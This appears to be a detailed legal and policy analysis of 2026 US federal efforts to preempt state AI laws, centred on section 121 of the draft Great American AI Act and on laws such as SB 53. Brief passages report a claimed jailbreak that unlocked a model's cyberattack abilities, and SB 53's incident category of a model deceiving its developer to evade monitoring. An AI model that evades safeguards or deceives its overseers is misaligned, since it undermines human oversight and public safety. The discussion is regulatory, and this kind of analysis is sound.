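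Commerce missed the deadline and had still not published the list as of May, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's newsletter *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The FCC's 90 days therefore had not begun.

The FCC would have had trouble preempting state laws anyway. An agency can do that only under powers Congress has given it, and Bullock, who analyzed a leaked draft of the order with the same FCC provision, found none that fit. The Communications Act gives the FCC some authority over telecommunications and information services, but under existing precedents AI systems are neither. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who called trying to use the act to preempt state AI laws a "Quixotic exercise in futility". The FCC could still suggest a standard, but Congress would have to enact it to preempt state laws.

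Trump had asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law preempts state laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs". On July 1, more than three months late, the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement and invited comments until the end of the month. It argues that a company deceives consumers if it secretly distorts a model's answers for ideological ends. A state law that requires such distortion would therefore conflict with the federal ban on deception and be "impliedly preempted" to that extent. The FTC's example was Colorado's AI act, which it said appeared to coerce companies into changing outputs to suit the state's ideology.

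This argument would succeed in court only if a state law actually conflicted with federal law. A state law against discriminatory hiring software does not obviously require anyone to deceive a customer, and a company could disclose how it had adjusted the software. The International Center for Law & Economics told the FTC that the agency's discussion of preemption was so brief it might mislead courts and companies, and that implied preemption fits poorly with the FTC Act. It suggested a narrower reading, in which obeying a state law would be no defense against a federal charge of deception. A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself, as Bullock notes, but a company could cite one in a lawsuit.

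The administration also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's act on April 24. The Justice Department said the act forced models to "produce false results or promote ideological bias". It also objected that the act exempted discriminatory algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The same afternoon, Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction. According to Jenner & Block, xAI would make that request after the state finished writing its rules. Within hours, Chief Judge Daniel Domenico approved both the Justice Department's entry into the case and the pause in enforcement, Cole reports in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. These were procedural orders, and Domenico did not rule on whether the act was constitutional.

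Colorado's legislature then rewrote the act to focus on technology that results in "consequential decisions" about consumers, Westword reports. The administration got a milder law without winning in court, but it is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had signed the original act, disliked it enough that he had supported federal preemption to get rid of it. Axios asked whether the suit was part of the work of the litigation task force Trump had ordered, and the department did not immediately respond (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

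In August the department backed xAI again, against a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which uses AI to make fake nude images of real people. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its views in someone else's case.

The White House's argument for keeping the states out of model development fits neither case. Colorado's act imposed duties on developers, but it concerned particular decisions about people's jobs, loans and schooling. Minnesota was trying to stop a particular product or function. Its ban might be hard to classify if a company could comply only by retraining its image model, but the harm the state wanted to prevent clearly comes from how the model is used.

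### Did the White House spare chatbot laws?

The administration also pressured state legislatures, mostly Republican ones. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes a Tennessee bill by Senator Ken Yager, a Republican, that regulated both frontier models and companion chatbots. On March 24, Yager promoted the bill to a committee as a way to protect children. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he supported an amendment that removed the rules on frontier models.

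In Missouri, opponents of a broad AI liability bill warned that the state could lose $900 million in federal broadband funding. Bills on frontier models in Nebraska, Florida and Utah also stalled or changed under federal pressure.

Bullock had expected the federal funding to matter more than the lawsuits. Federal broadband grants total $42.45 billion, of which more than $21 billion may be left for purposes other than building networks, and Trump's order targeted that portion. Large, rich states such as California and New York could afford to lose their share. Poorer Republican states with many rural residents would find that harder, and their politicians had less reason to oppose Trump. The five states in MultiState's account are all Republican-led, while Democrats govern all three states that have enacted frontier laws.

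It's unclear whether the administration could legally withhold the money. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down a similar attempt by the Transportation Department to make grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. The court found that the department had exceeded the authority Congress gave it, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions. States could make the same arguments about broadband funding. But as Bullock points out, they might wait years for a ruling, and that prospect could be enough to make a legislature drop a bill.

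The White House resisted state rules on frontier models but let bills on companion chatbots proceed. In Tennessee, a single bill contained both kinds of rules, and only the chatbot rules survived. In practice, this looks like a division by layer, where states can regulate a product but not the model underneath it.

The other explanation is that the White House was sparing laws about children. MultiState attributes the popularity of chatbot bills to the December order's exemption for child safety. State laws on products that are not mainly about children help distinguish between the two explanations. The administration went to court against one such law, Colorado's act on hiring and lending. The Justice Department also sided with the company against Minnesota's nudification ban, which protects children along with everyone else. On this evidence, the administration made an exception for one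 popular subject and did not generally leave the regulation of products to the states.

That conclusion is tentative. MultiState's account covers one legislative season, and a bill can stall for many reasons besides a call from Washington. The administration may also have changed its approach between the December order, which draws no line between development and use, and the March recommendations, which draw one. But the Minnesota filing came five months after those recommendations.

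### Federal control of a finished model

The export control order of June 12 restricted AI models far more strictly than any state had, and Congress had passed no statute for that purpose. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, so it shut off both models for everybody.

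The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarizes press reports that an American company had told officials researchers could use one to reach the models' full cyberattack abilities, such as writing working code to exploit unknown flaws in software. Anthropic had seen a demonstration and disagreed. It said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, that this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the order gave no details that outsiders could use to check either account.

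Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells a company that it needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that such letters are fairly routine for chip sales to China. Using one to cut off every foreign national in the world was new. One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, so it hardly explains why Commerce required a license for Canadian civilians.

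A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, which would probably include handing over the weights. But a Fable user never sees the weights, and only sends questions to Anthropic's servers and gets answers back. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

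Commerce's best reply may be that access could slowly leak some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the export rules already deal with a similar case. They do not treat giving a foreigner inside the United States the version of a program that a computer runs as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

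On June 26 Commerce allowed some "trusted partners", and Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. The same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Earlier in June Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models, but companies now had considerably less freedom to refuse, because Commerce had shown them what could happen if officials were unhappy with a release.

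The Fable order also suggests that Washington's special interest extends beyond development. Commerce restricted who could use two models that Anthropic had already finished and released, and much of the dispute was over safeguards that a company can partly build outside the weights. If national security justifies federal control, that control has to extend to deployment, which the Great American AI Act draft would otherwise leave open to state regulation.

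Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear and fair technical standards. Just Security similarly argued that unless the administration was willing to consider broader safety rules, it might have only private, one-off orders to use.

In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Within a week, US Attorney General Todd Blanche rejected the idea of new AI laws and pointed to existing ones (Charles, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*, 2026). *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department set up a task force in November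 to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, and describes the task force as the department's main link to a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force.

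## What does the Great American AI Act's line say, and how would a court read it?

The White House asked Congress to keep the states out of AI development but did not define the term. The House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines it in section 121, which covers the ban on state law, its exceptions and the definitions in less than three of the bill's 269 pages. Baeza Garcia reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) that a stand-alone House bill took over the draft's provisions on audits and transparency reports in July. Lawyers are still arguing over the wording of section 121.

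### What counts as development

Under the Act, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would also bind cities, counties and other local governments. It would cover laws that states have already passed, and it would bar even state rules that match the federal ones, which the pesticide clause in *Durnell* allowed.

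The draft defines a model as only the weights that machine learning produces from training data. This leaves out most of company B's tutor, including its interface, standing instructions and filters.

Development is what a developer does with a model, or directs others to do, before deploying it. The draft's examples are choosing training objectives, changing the weights by training or fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model meets the safety or capability thresholds for release. These are only examples, so other acts, such as collecting training data, would probably count too.

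A developer is whoever sets the objectives of training and carries out or directs that training. Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model becomes the developer of the new version. B would therefore very likely count as the developer of its tutoring model, even if the fine-tuning ran on company A's computers and B never received the weights.

### All models, but few developers

The ban covers any model, whatever its size or purpose. It would include a bank's credit-scoring model with forty weights, as long as machine learning had set them. The federal duties apply to far fewer companies. Only developers of frontier models, which the draft identifies by computing power and revenue, would have to publish transparency reports, and only the largest would need safety plans and auditors. Nothing in section 121 limits the ban to frontier models, although the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down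 the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes it as covering them.

For most models, the draft would remove state rules on development without replacing them. This seems at least partly deliberate. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the draft would displace a California law on training-data summaries, which applies to startups and open-source developers as well as large labs, and would limit transparency reporting to the frontier. Below the frontier, this looks more like the airline statute, under which neither government regulated fares, than like a division of labor.

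The Act would also leave a smaller gap in the regulation of frontier models. The largest developers would have a year after enactment to publish their safety plans, but the ban on state law has no such delay. California's requirement that they publish a plan could lapse months before the federal requirement began.

### Two meanings of "deploy"

Development ends when a developer deploys the model, and the draft defines "deploy" twice. For the federal duties, section 101 defines it as making a frontier model available to a third party, unless the third party is only helping to develop or assess the model. Section 121's definition covers making any AI model "available for use, copying, or combination with other software". It doesn't mention third parties or the exception for development and assessment.

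Suppose A gives an outside laboratory early access to a new model to look for dangerous abilities. This arguably counts as deployment under section 121, because the laboratory can use the model, even though it does not count as deployment for the federal duties. If so, development would be over, and a state could regulate what A did next, perhaps including the decision to release the model publicly.

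A court would probably resist that result, since the definition of development expressly includes evaluating a model and deciding whether to release it. But to do so, it might have to read into section 121 an exception for testers that the drafters put only in section 101, and judges often assume that such differences are deliberate. The missing reference to a third party raises a similar problem for models that a company uses only internally. Congress could fix both problems by using one definition throughout.

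### What the exceptions protect

The broadest exception protects state laws that apply to activities "upon or after the deployment of an artificial intelligence model". It specifically includes laws on offering, distributing or using any system, product or service that incorporates a model or derives from one. A state rule on offering AI tutors to ten-year-olds fits those words easily.

The exception is less clear about B's fine-tuning, but a court would more likely ask whether B had deployed its own version yet than whether A had deployed the original. Read literally, the exception could let states regulate most fine-tuning, because B began after A had deployed *a* model. But section 121 also lists fine-tuning as development and makes the fine-tuner a developer, and those words would have very little effect on the literal reading.

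Another exception preserves any "remedy existing under the common law". If A's training made the tutor dangerous, an injured pupil could still sue for negligence or defective design, and Trahan's office says product liability claims would survive. This avoids a repeat of *Durnell*. It also divides power oddly within each state, because the legislature could not order A to remove certain material from its training data, but a jury could make A pay damages for leaving it in. If the legislature created a new right to sue over negligent training, the exception would not protect that right, because it would be statutory.

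These protections provide only that "nothing in this section" preempts the laws they cover. A could still argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that a verdict obstructs another part of the federal scheme, such as the system of safety plans and licensed auditors. That argument looks weak because the draft doesn't tell A how to train a model, but the protections don't rule it out.

The draft also preserves both the powers it gives the states, such as an attorney general's power to sue under the federal rules, and state laws that support those powers.

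The whole section would expire after three years, which Trahan's office says would keep Congress engaged and let it take account of case law and changes in the technology. There may not be much case law by then, because three years is a short time for a company to sue, appeals courts to disagree, and the Supreme Court to settle the matter.

### Would a court look at wording or effect?

Judges could apply "specifically regulating" in two ways. Under a facial test, they would ask whether the state law's text names and regulates model development. Under a functional test, they would look at what the law makes companies do, so a rule that never mentioned training could still fail if companies had to retrain their models to obey it.

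The federal anti-spam law, CAN-SPAM, has a clause that calls for a facial test, in which a court looks at the wording of the state law. The clause, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, displaces any state law that "expressly regulates" the sending of commercial email, except for bans on falsity and deception. Inside Privacy, a law blog, reports that a court held that CAN-SPAM preempted a suit under Michigan's anti-spam law. Trespass law isn't preempted, even when someone uses it against a spammer, because it isn't specific to email. If section 121 had used the word "expressly", a state could protect most chatbot laws by not mentioning training, weights or testing in them.

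The leading case for a functional test is the Supreme Court's *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which also concerned pigs but is separate from *National Pork Producers*. In 2008 the Humane Society released undercover video of workers at a California slaughterhouse dragging, kicking and shocking cows that could not walk. California responded by strengthening its law on animals that could not walk. Slaughterhouses could not buy or receive them, butcher them for food or sell their meat, and had to euthanize them immediately.

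Federal law let a slaughterhouse keep a pig that could not walk and, if an inspector approved, turn it into meat. It also barred states from adding to or departing from the federal requirements for a slaughterhouse's "premises, facilities and operations". The Humane Society argued that California's ban on selling meat from such pigs was allowed because it applied only after the slaughterhouse finished its operations. The Court rejected this argument and held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" to run their operations as California wanted. Otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that disobeyed it.

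If a state banned the sale of any AI tutor whose model had learned from pupils' private essays, it would in practice be regulating training, even though the ban formally applied to sales. Under the Court's reasoning, the ban would probably be invalid.

But the Court distinguished California's law from state bans on slaughtering horses for food, which lower courts had upheld. It took no position on whether those decisions were right, but noted that such bans work "at a remove" from the slaughterhouse. Under a ban, no horses arrive, so the state has no need to regulate how workers handle them. A state that banned AI companions for young children might similarly argue that it was keeping a kind of product from them without telling anyone how to train a model.

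Eight years earlier, in *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004), the Supreme Court had rejected a similar distinction between making a product and buying it. The air quality agency for the Los Angeles area required operators of buses, garbage trucks, street sweepers and other fleets to choose cleaner vehicles when they added or replaced any. The Clean Air Act barred states and localities from enforcing "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles. Lower courts had upheld the agency's rules because they applied to buyers rather than manufacturers.

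Justice Scalia, writing for eight justices, found no such distinction in the statute. He wrote that a manufacturer's right to sell an approved vehicle "is meaningless in the absence of a purchaser's right to buy" it. The Court sent the case back without striking down all the rules, leaving open questions such as whether some of them governed only the government's own purchases. Justice Souter dissented, relying partly on the presumption against preemption. He would have let the agency require fleets to buy clean engines that were already on the market.

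This case would help A if a state told private schools to buy only tutors whose models met a state training standard. It offers less guidance on a public school district's own contracts because of the question the Court left open. The Court's reasoning also depended on the word "standard". An emission standard describes the vehicle, no matter who has to comply with it, whereas section 121 concerns laws that regulate an activity.

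### Bullock's prediction and Chilson's answer

Bullock says that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He considers it narrower than "relating to", which can cover any state law with a connection to the federal subject, but broader than "expressly regulates". Relying on *National Meat* and similar cases, he predicts that courts would apply a functional test to stop states from evading the ban through clever drafting. A law would probably be preempted if its main function was to regulate development, or if a company could realistically comply only by changing how it developed a model.

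Chilson replies in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* that Bullock keeps writing "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". Only a few companies train frontier models, but huge numbers of companies and hobbyists build systems on top of models. State laws often call these builders developers too, although under section 121 most of what they do comes after deployment. Chilson therefore reads the ban as "extremely narrow". Even if Bullock is right about the functional test, Chilson argues, the ban would displace few laws, because companies can obey most of them without changing a model's weights.

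Chilson is right about the definition. For the ban, the drafters limited "model" to weights, though they used a broader definition that includes software components in a section on voluntary documentation. But the definition doesn't settle whether the ban covers a product law that a company can obey only by retraining its model. Chilson doubts that such a law would "specifically" regulate model development, but admits that the answer isn't obvious.

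The rest of section 121 gives him some support. The purpose stated in its opening findings is to preempt state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, which suggests that a law's aim matters rather than its side effects. The exception for laws on offering and using products is more important. Scalia emphasized that the Clean Air Act's ban was categorical and had no exception for rules on purchases. The meat inspection clause likewise had no express exception for sales, and California's sales ban was part of a statute that directly regulated how slaughterhouses handled pigs.

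A court would therefore have good reason to give a law about chatbots more leeway than the Supreme Court gave California. Bullock accepts that the exception would probably protect some laws that affect development without targeting it. His prediction is most convincing for laws that dictate training in effect but not in name. It is less convincing for a law that sets a goal for a product and lets the company choose how to meet it, even if some companies would choose to retrain.

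### Which laws are general?

The choice between wording and effect also arises in the exception for laws "of general applicability", which the draft does not define. Trahan's office gives civil rights, workplace and consumer privacy laws as examples. It is fairly clear that such laws must not single out AI, but *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (Bullock 2025) shows that there is little agreement on what else the term means.

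He uses the example of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from unauthorized copies of their voices. The act applies to copies made with any technology, so its wording looks general. But legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made imitations of famous voices more accurate. A judge who cared about their purpose might conclude that the law was about AI.

Other laws have the opposite problem. Legislators wrote them without thinking of AI, but they burden it more than other technologies. For example, an old privacy law might apply the same rule to all businesses, requiring them to erase a customer's information on request. A shop could comply by deleting a row from its database. Complying would be much harder for A if it had trained its model on the information, because it might have to train the model again.

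Bullock found little case law to help with either kind of law and expects courts to reach different conclusions. CAN-SPAM has a clearer exception, for state laws that "are not specific to electronic mail". An exception for laws "not specific to AI" would protect the privacy law and, judging by its wording, the ELVIS Act.

The uncertainty matters less in section 121 than it did in the much broader 2025 moratorium, because a law needs section 121's exception only if it specifically regulates model development. The ELVIS Act seems to regulate the copying of voices rather than the making of models. Americans for Responsible Innovation would disagree, because it believes the only ways to stop a model from imitating an artist are to train it not to or to remove the artist's work from the training data.

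### Four rules for a tutoring chatbot

Suppose a state adopts four rules that affect the tutor. A must publish a summary of its training data. B must test its fine-tuned weights before release. The service must direct suicidal users to a crisis line. It must also be incapable of encouraging self-harm.

The Act would almost certainly preempt the training-data rule. Trahan's office expects the draft to preempt California's similar law, and Chilson accepts that parts of that law arguably regulate model development. The state could reply that A may publish the summary on the day of release, which is "upon" deployment, and that the rule doesn't change how A trains its model. That is a reasonable argument from the text, but the rule concerns only how A made its model, and a court would probably treat the publication date as a technicality. Federal law would not replace the rule with a similar requirement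 even if A were a frontier developer, because A's transparency report would have to cover matters such as the model's languages, intended uses and catastrophic risks, but not its training data.

The draft would preempt the rule on testing weights under either legal test. The rule refers to a model's weights, B is a developer under the draft, and the draft lists evaluating a model before release as an example of development. No federal testing or reporting duty would replace the rule unless B were also a frontier developer.

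The state would do better to require B to test the whole tutor, including its instructions and filters, before offering it to pupils, because that rule is about offering a product. The rule might still end up in court. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* warns that the line is harder to draw where a law requires a company to change how it tests or designs a model before release.

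The crisis-line rule should survive. B can comply without changing any weights, by adding a filter that recognizes signs of suicidal thinking and displays a telephone number. The rule doesn't mention development or indirectly regulate training, so B would have little to argue under either test.

The self-harm rule is the disputed one. It would survive a facial test because its text regulates a service and does not mention models. Americans for Responsible Innovation regards such requirements as development-level "by definition" because it thinks a company can meet them only by training the model differently. Bullock thinks courts might or might not find child-safety chatbot laws preempted if companies can realistically satisfy them only through training. Chilson would point B to safeguards outside the model.

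Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes the draft, so it has reason to read the ban broadly. Chilson supports preemption and has reason to reassure critics that the ban is narrow. If the draft became law and B challenged the rule, B's lawyers would want to quote Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the state's lawyers would want to quote Chilson.

The word "incapable" causes much of the trouble. If the state required B to take reasonable measures against encouraging self-harm, B could rely on filters and instructions, and the rule would probably survive for the same reasons as the crisis-line rule. Under an absolute requirement, B could argue that it has to change the model because some harmful answers will always get past a filter. The state could answer that B may comply however it likes, and that the draft expressly leaves states free to regulate how companies offer their products.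 The state has the better argument from the text, but under a functional test it would also need evidence that B can meet the requirement without retraining.

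## Which state laws would fall on which side?

Most real AI statutes impose several duties, on different companies and at different times, whereas each of the four invented rules for the tutoring chatbot imposed only one. Courts usually compare federal law with one state requirement at a time, and they leave the rest of an act in force if it still makes sense alone. But a company might argue that Section 121 would bar a whole act if model development is its main subject, because the section covers "any law or regulation" that specifically regulates model development.

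A fact sheet from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, lists three frontier safety laws that the draft would "federalize": California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The laws it lists as preempted are California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of California's SB 942, on watermarks. The office gives all of these only as examples. A court would give the fact sheet much less weight than the text of section 121, which supports only some of the list.

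### SB 53, duty by duty

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts extra duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

The heaviest duty requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The last item closely matches the draft's own example of development. California lets developers choose their own danger thresholds, so the state's lawyers could argue that the act only makes a company describe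 its decisions. But a company that ignores its framework breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek penalties. This duty would be preempted whether a court looked at the act's wording or its effect.

A few parts of the framework, such as the plan for responding to incidents, also concern models the public already uses. California could probably keep a framework limited to those models, but its legislature would have to write one.

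The act's transparency report is harder to classify. A frontier developer must publish it "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model, and the draft protects state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment. A report published on release day satisfies both phrases. The basic version gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. Because this works like a product label, the exception for laws on offering products should protect the requirement to publish it.

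Large developers have to add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The draft would probably preempt this requirement, because the summaries describe what the developer did before release and the draft expressly counts evaluating a model as development. Little would change for most companies, since the draft would require nearly the same report. However, the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft covers only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, a minimum that the state laws don't have.

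SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Incidents include theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to injury or death. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

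If the model is already on the market, the exception for activities after deployment should protect the reporting duty. For incidents before release, the state has the more technical argument that they are not development, which the draft defines as acts that a developer performs or directs. A thief copying the weights is not the developer, and a model that escapes control is not carrying out its developer's directions. The company would answer that California is supervising its training runs by demanding reports on what goes wrong in them. A court could accept either argument.

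The federal reporting duty would differ from the one it replaced. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft covers incidents that cause no actual harm but leaves out deception by a model. Developers would have to report stolen weights even if nobody got hurt, but they might not have to report a model that deceived its monitors unless the deception also counted as a failed safeguard or a loss of control.

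A large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Which side that duty falls on depends on whether using a model inside the company counts as deploying it, which section 121 leaves unclear.

### Does a whistleblower rule regulate development?

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Trahan's office lists whistleblower protection among the state standards the draft would federalize.

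Section 121's ban doesn't obviously cover a state rule against firing an engineer, even if the rule binds only model developers. Firing an engineer isn't something a company does to a model, and a rule against it is an employment rule. Because the rule singles out model developers, it doesn't qualify for the exception for generally applicable laws, but it needs that exception only if the ban covers it.

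The federal replacement, a House of Representatives draft, would protect workers at many more companies than SB 53 does, and would give them double back pay if they won. But it has an important weakness: it would protect them only when they reported a violation of federal law. Bullock calls this a serious defect, because a company might create a grave danger without breaking any law, and because state whistleblower laws already protect people who report lawbreaking. If SB 53's protection survived, employees in California would still be protected when they reported a danger that was legal. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of the act itself, but that protection would matter much less if the act's main duties no longer applied.

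SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That rule would probably survive too, since talking to the public isn't part of making a model. The draft would not affect CalCompute, the act's planned public computing cluster, or the act's own preemption clause, which stops California's cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

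### How New York and Illinois differ

The RAISE Act and SB 315 copy so much of California's SB 53 that their safety frameworks would fall on the same side as SB 53's, and the same arguments apply to their release reports. New York has no whistleblower rule to federalize, according to CSIS.

Only Illinois requires outside audits. CSIS recounts how similar proposals failed elsewhere. The first version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluators, but the requirement met fierce opposition and the signed text left it out. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. An auditor who checks how a developer controls catastrophic risk is largely checking work done before release, so the Illinois requirement would very likely be preempted. Illinois could try to keep audits of models already in use, but it would then run a second audit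 system alongside the federal one.

If state reporting duties still apply to released models, a developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to New York and Illinois, and 15 days to report it to California and CAISI. The sponsors want a single national standard, but their exception for activities after deployment could leave these different deadlines in place.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file information about their ownership and business with state agencies, and the draft has no equivalent. These requirements should survive for the same reason as California's whistleblower rule, which is that the draft would stop states from regulating an activity but not from regulating the companies that engage in it. Requiring a developer to disclose its owners doesn't affect how it trains its models. A developer could argue that the state collects the filings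 only to help enforce a preempted law, but that purpose alone would not make the filing requirement a regulation of training.

### Two kinds of developer

SB 53 and the draft both use "developer" to mean a company that trains a model. The sponsors kept this meaning in the FRONTIER Act, a bill they released in July (summarized section by section in Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Most other state AI laws use "developer" to mean a company that builds a product. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* explains that the definition determines who is responsible for training, testing and documentation, and whether their duties begin when they build a system or only when someone uses it.

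Because company B fine-tuned company A's model, it is a developer both under section 121 and as many state laws define the term. A state law on "developers" would therefore regulate some of B's work that the draft reserves to Washington and some that it leaves to the states. If B had instead made its tutor entirely from written instructions and filters, many state laws would still classify it as a developer, but section 121 would not, because B would never have changed the weights. All of B's work would then come after A had deployed the model, so a state could regulate how B designed and tested the tutor before pupils saw it.

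This difference is the strongest point in Chilson's reply to Bullock, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*. He is less convincing when he suggests that model developers are rare. Section 121 covers models of any size, so a small firm that trains its own program to rank job applicants is a model developer under the draft. Many such firms sell the kind of tool states want to regulate.

Americans for Responsible Innovation overlooks the opposite case. In its critique of the draft, the group describes developers as controlling the training data and weights, and deployers as having access to neither. That description doesn't fit B, which deploys a product and also fine-tunes the model inside it.

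The two texts also define "model" differently. SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", but in the draft the term covers only the weights. A lawyer for California could use this to argue that SB 53 regulates systems. The argument would probably fail, because the act then defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, but the mismatch could cause trouble in closer cases.

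### Training data and watermarks

Nearly everyone expects the draft to preempt California's AB 2013. According to the summary of existing law that the California Legislature attached to SB 53, AB 2013 requires the developer of a generative AI "system or service" to post documentation about the training data before making it available to Californians, and again for each substantial modification. Bullock is almost certain that the draft would preempt the law, Trahan's office also expects this, and Chilson partly accepts it.

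California has a better case than this agreement suggests. Trahan's office describes AB 2013 as a law about "model developers", but it applies to whoever develops the system or service, and the draft protects laws on offering systems. B, for instance, must post its documentation only because it is about to put its tutor on the market.

Still, AB 2013 requires B to disclose how someone trained the model, not the tutor's instructions, filters or price. The law would therefore probably be preempted, like the hypothetical training-data rule.

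The sponsors' list includes SB 942, which Trahan's office describes as requiring AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their products generate. The office expects the draft to preempt part of it but doesn't say which part. Neither Bullock nor Chilson includes SB 942 among the laws he expects the draft to preempt.

A state law that requires watermarks from companies with a million monthly users should survive a facial test, because it covers what people make with a product after its release, and a company can't have that many users before it has released anything. The law should usually survive a functional test too, because a company can comply without changing the model's weights. Developers can train some models to put a hidden mark in everything they produce, but a company can also use separate software to add a mark or label once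 the image exists. The draft would have CAISI develop voluntary guidelines on watermarking, but these wouldn't by themselves conflict with a mandatory state rule.

Trahan's office may be thinking of watermarks that developers build into a model during training, or it may read the ban more broadly than the text suggests. If it does read the ban more broadly, states with chatbot laws have reason to worry. A sponsor who thinks that a rule on labeling a product's output regulates model development might think the same about a rule on what a chatbot tells a child. The sponsors could remove the doubt by naming the SB 942 provisions they want to displace.

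### Automated decisions

The sharpest disagreement is over Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaced the state's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. Bullock thinks the draft would "almost certainly" preempt it. Chilson answers that it is "almost certainly wrong" to say the draft would preempt the entire law.

Chilson describes the law as covering technology that processes personal data and produces outputs used to make, guide or assist decisions about individuals. The law regulates its use in consequential decisions, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. A bank that uses the technology to assess a loan application is using a product and may have had no part in training the model. The draft explicitly allows states to regulate use. Chilson is right that these parts of the law would survive, and Bullock doesn't explain why they would not.

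The duties on developers are less secure. Colorado applies them to companies that develop decision tools or components intended for such tools. Chilson believes most of these companies aren't model developers, but he offers no count, and a vendor can easily train a small scoring model of its own. Suppose a firm trains one on an employer's past hiring records and sells it as recruitment software. A requirement to give each customer instructions and a description of the software's limits should survive, because the firm could meet it when it delivered the product. A requirement to test the model for bias before release would regulate what the draft calls development. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that many state laws mix these two kinds of duty, so a court would have to review Colorado's developer provisions one by one.

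Losing even a few of these laws could weaken the rest. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that most discriminatory systems are not designed to discriminate, and that only the developer has the records that would show how a system came to treat people differently. A state might keep its rule against biased hiring software but lose its power to make developers preserve those records.

This is a real drawback, though the group overstates it. An employer can compare how often its software rejects men and women without knowing anything about the training data. The draft also leaves generally applicable civil rights laws in force, and a person who sues under one can ask the court to order the developer to hand over relevant documents. But such an order comes only after someone has been harmed and has found a lawyer, and the developer may never have written down the most useful information.

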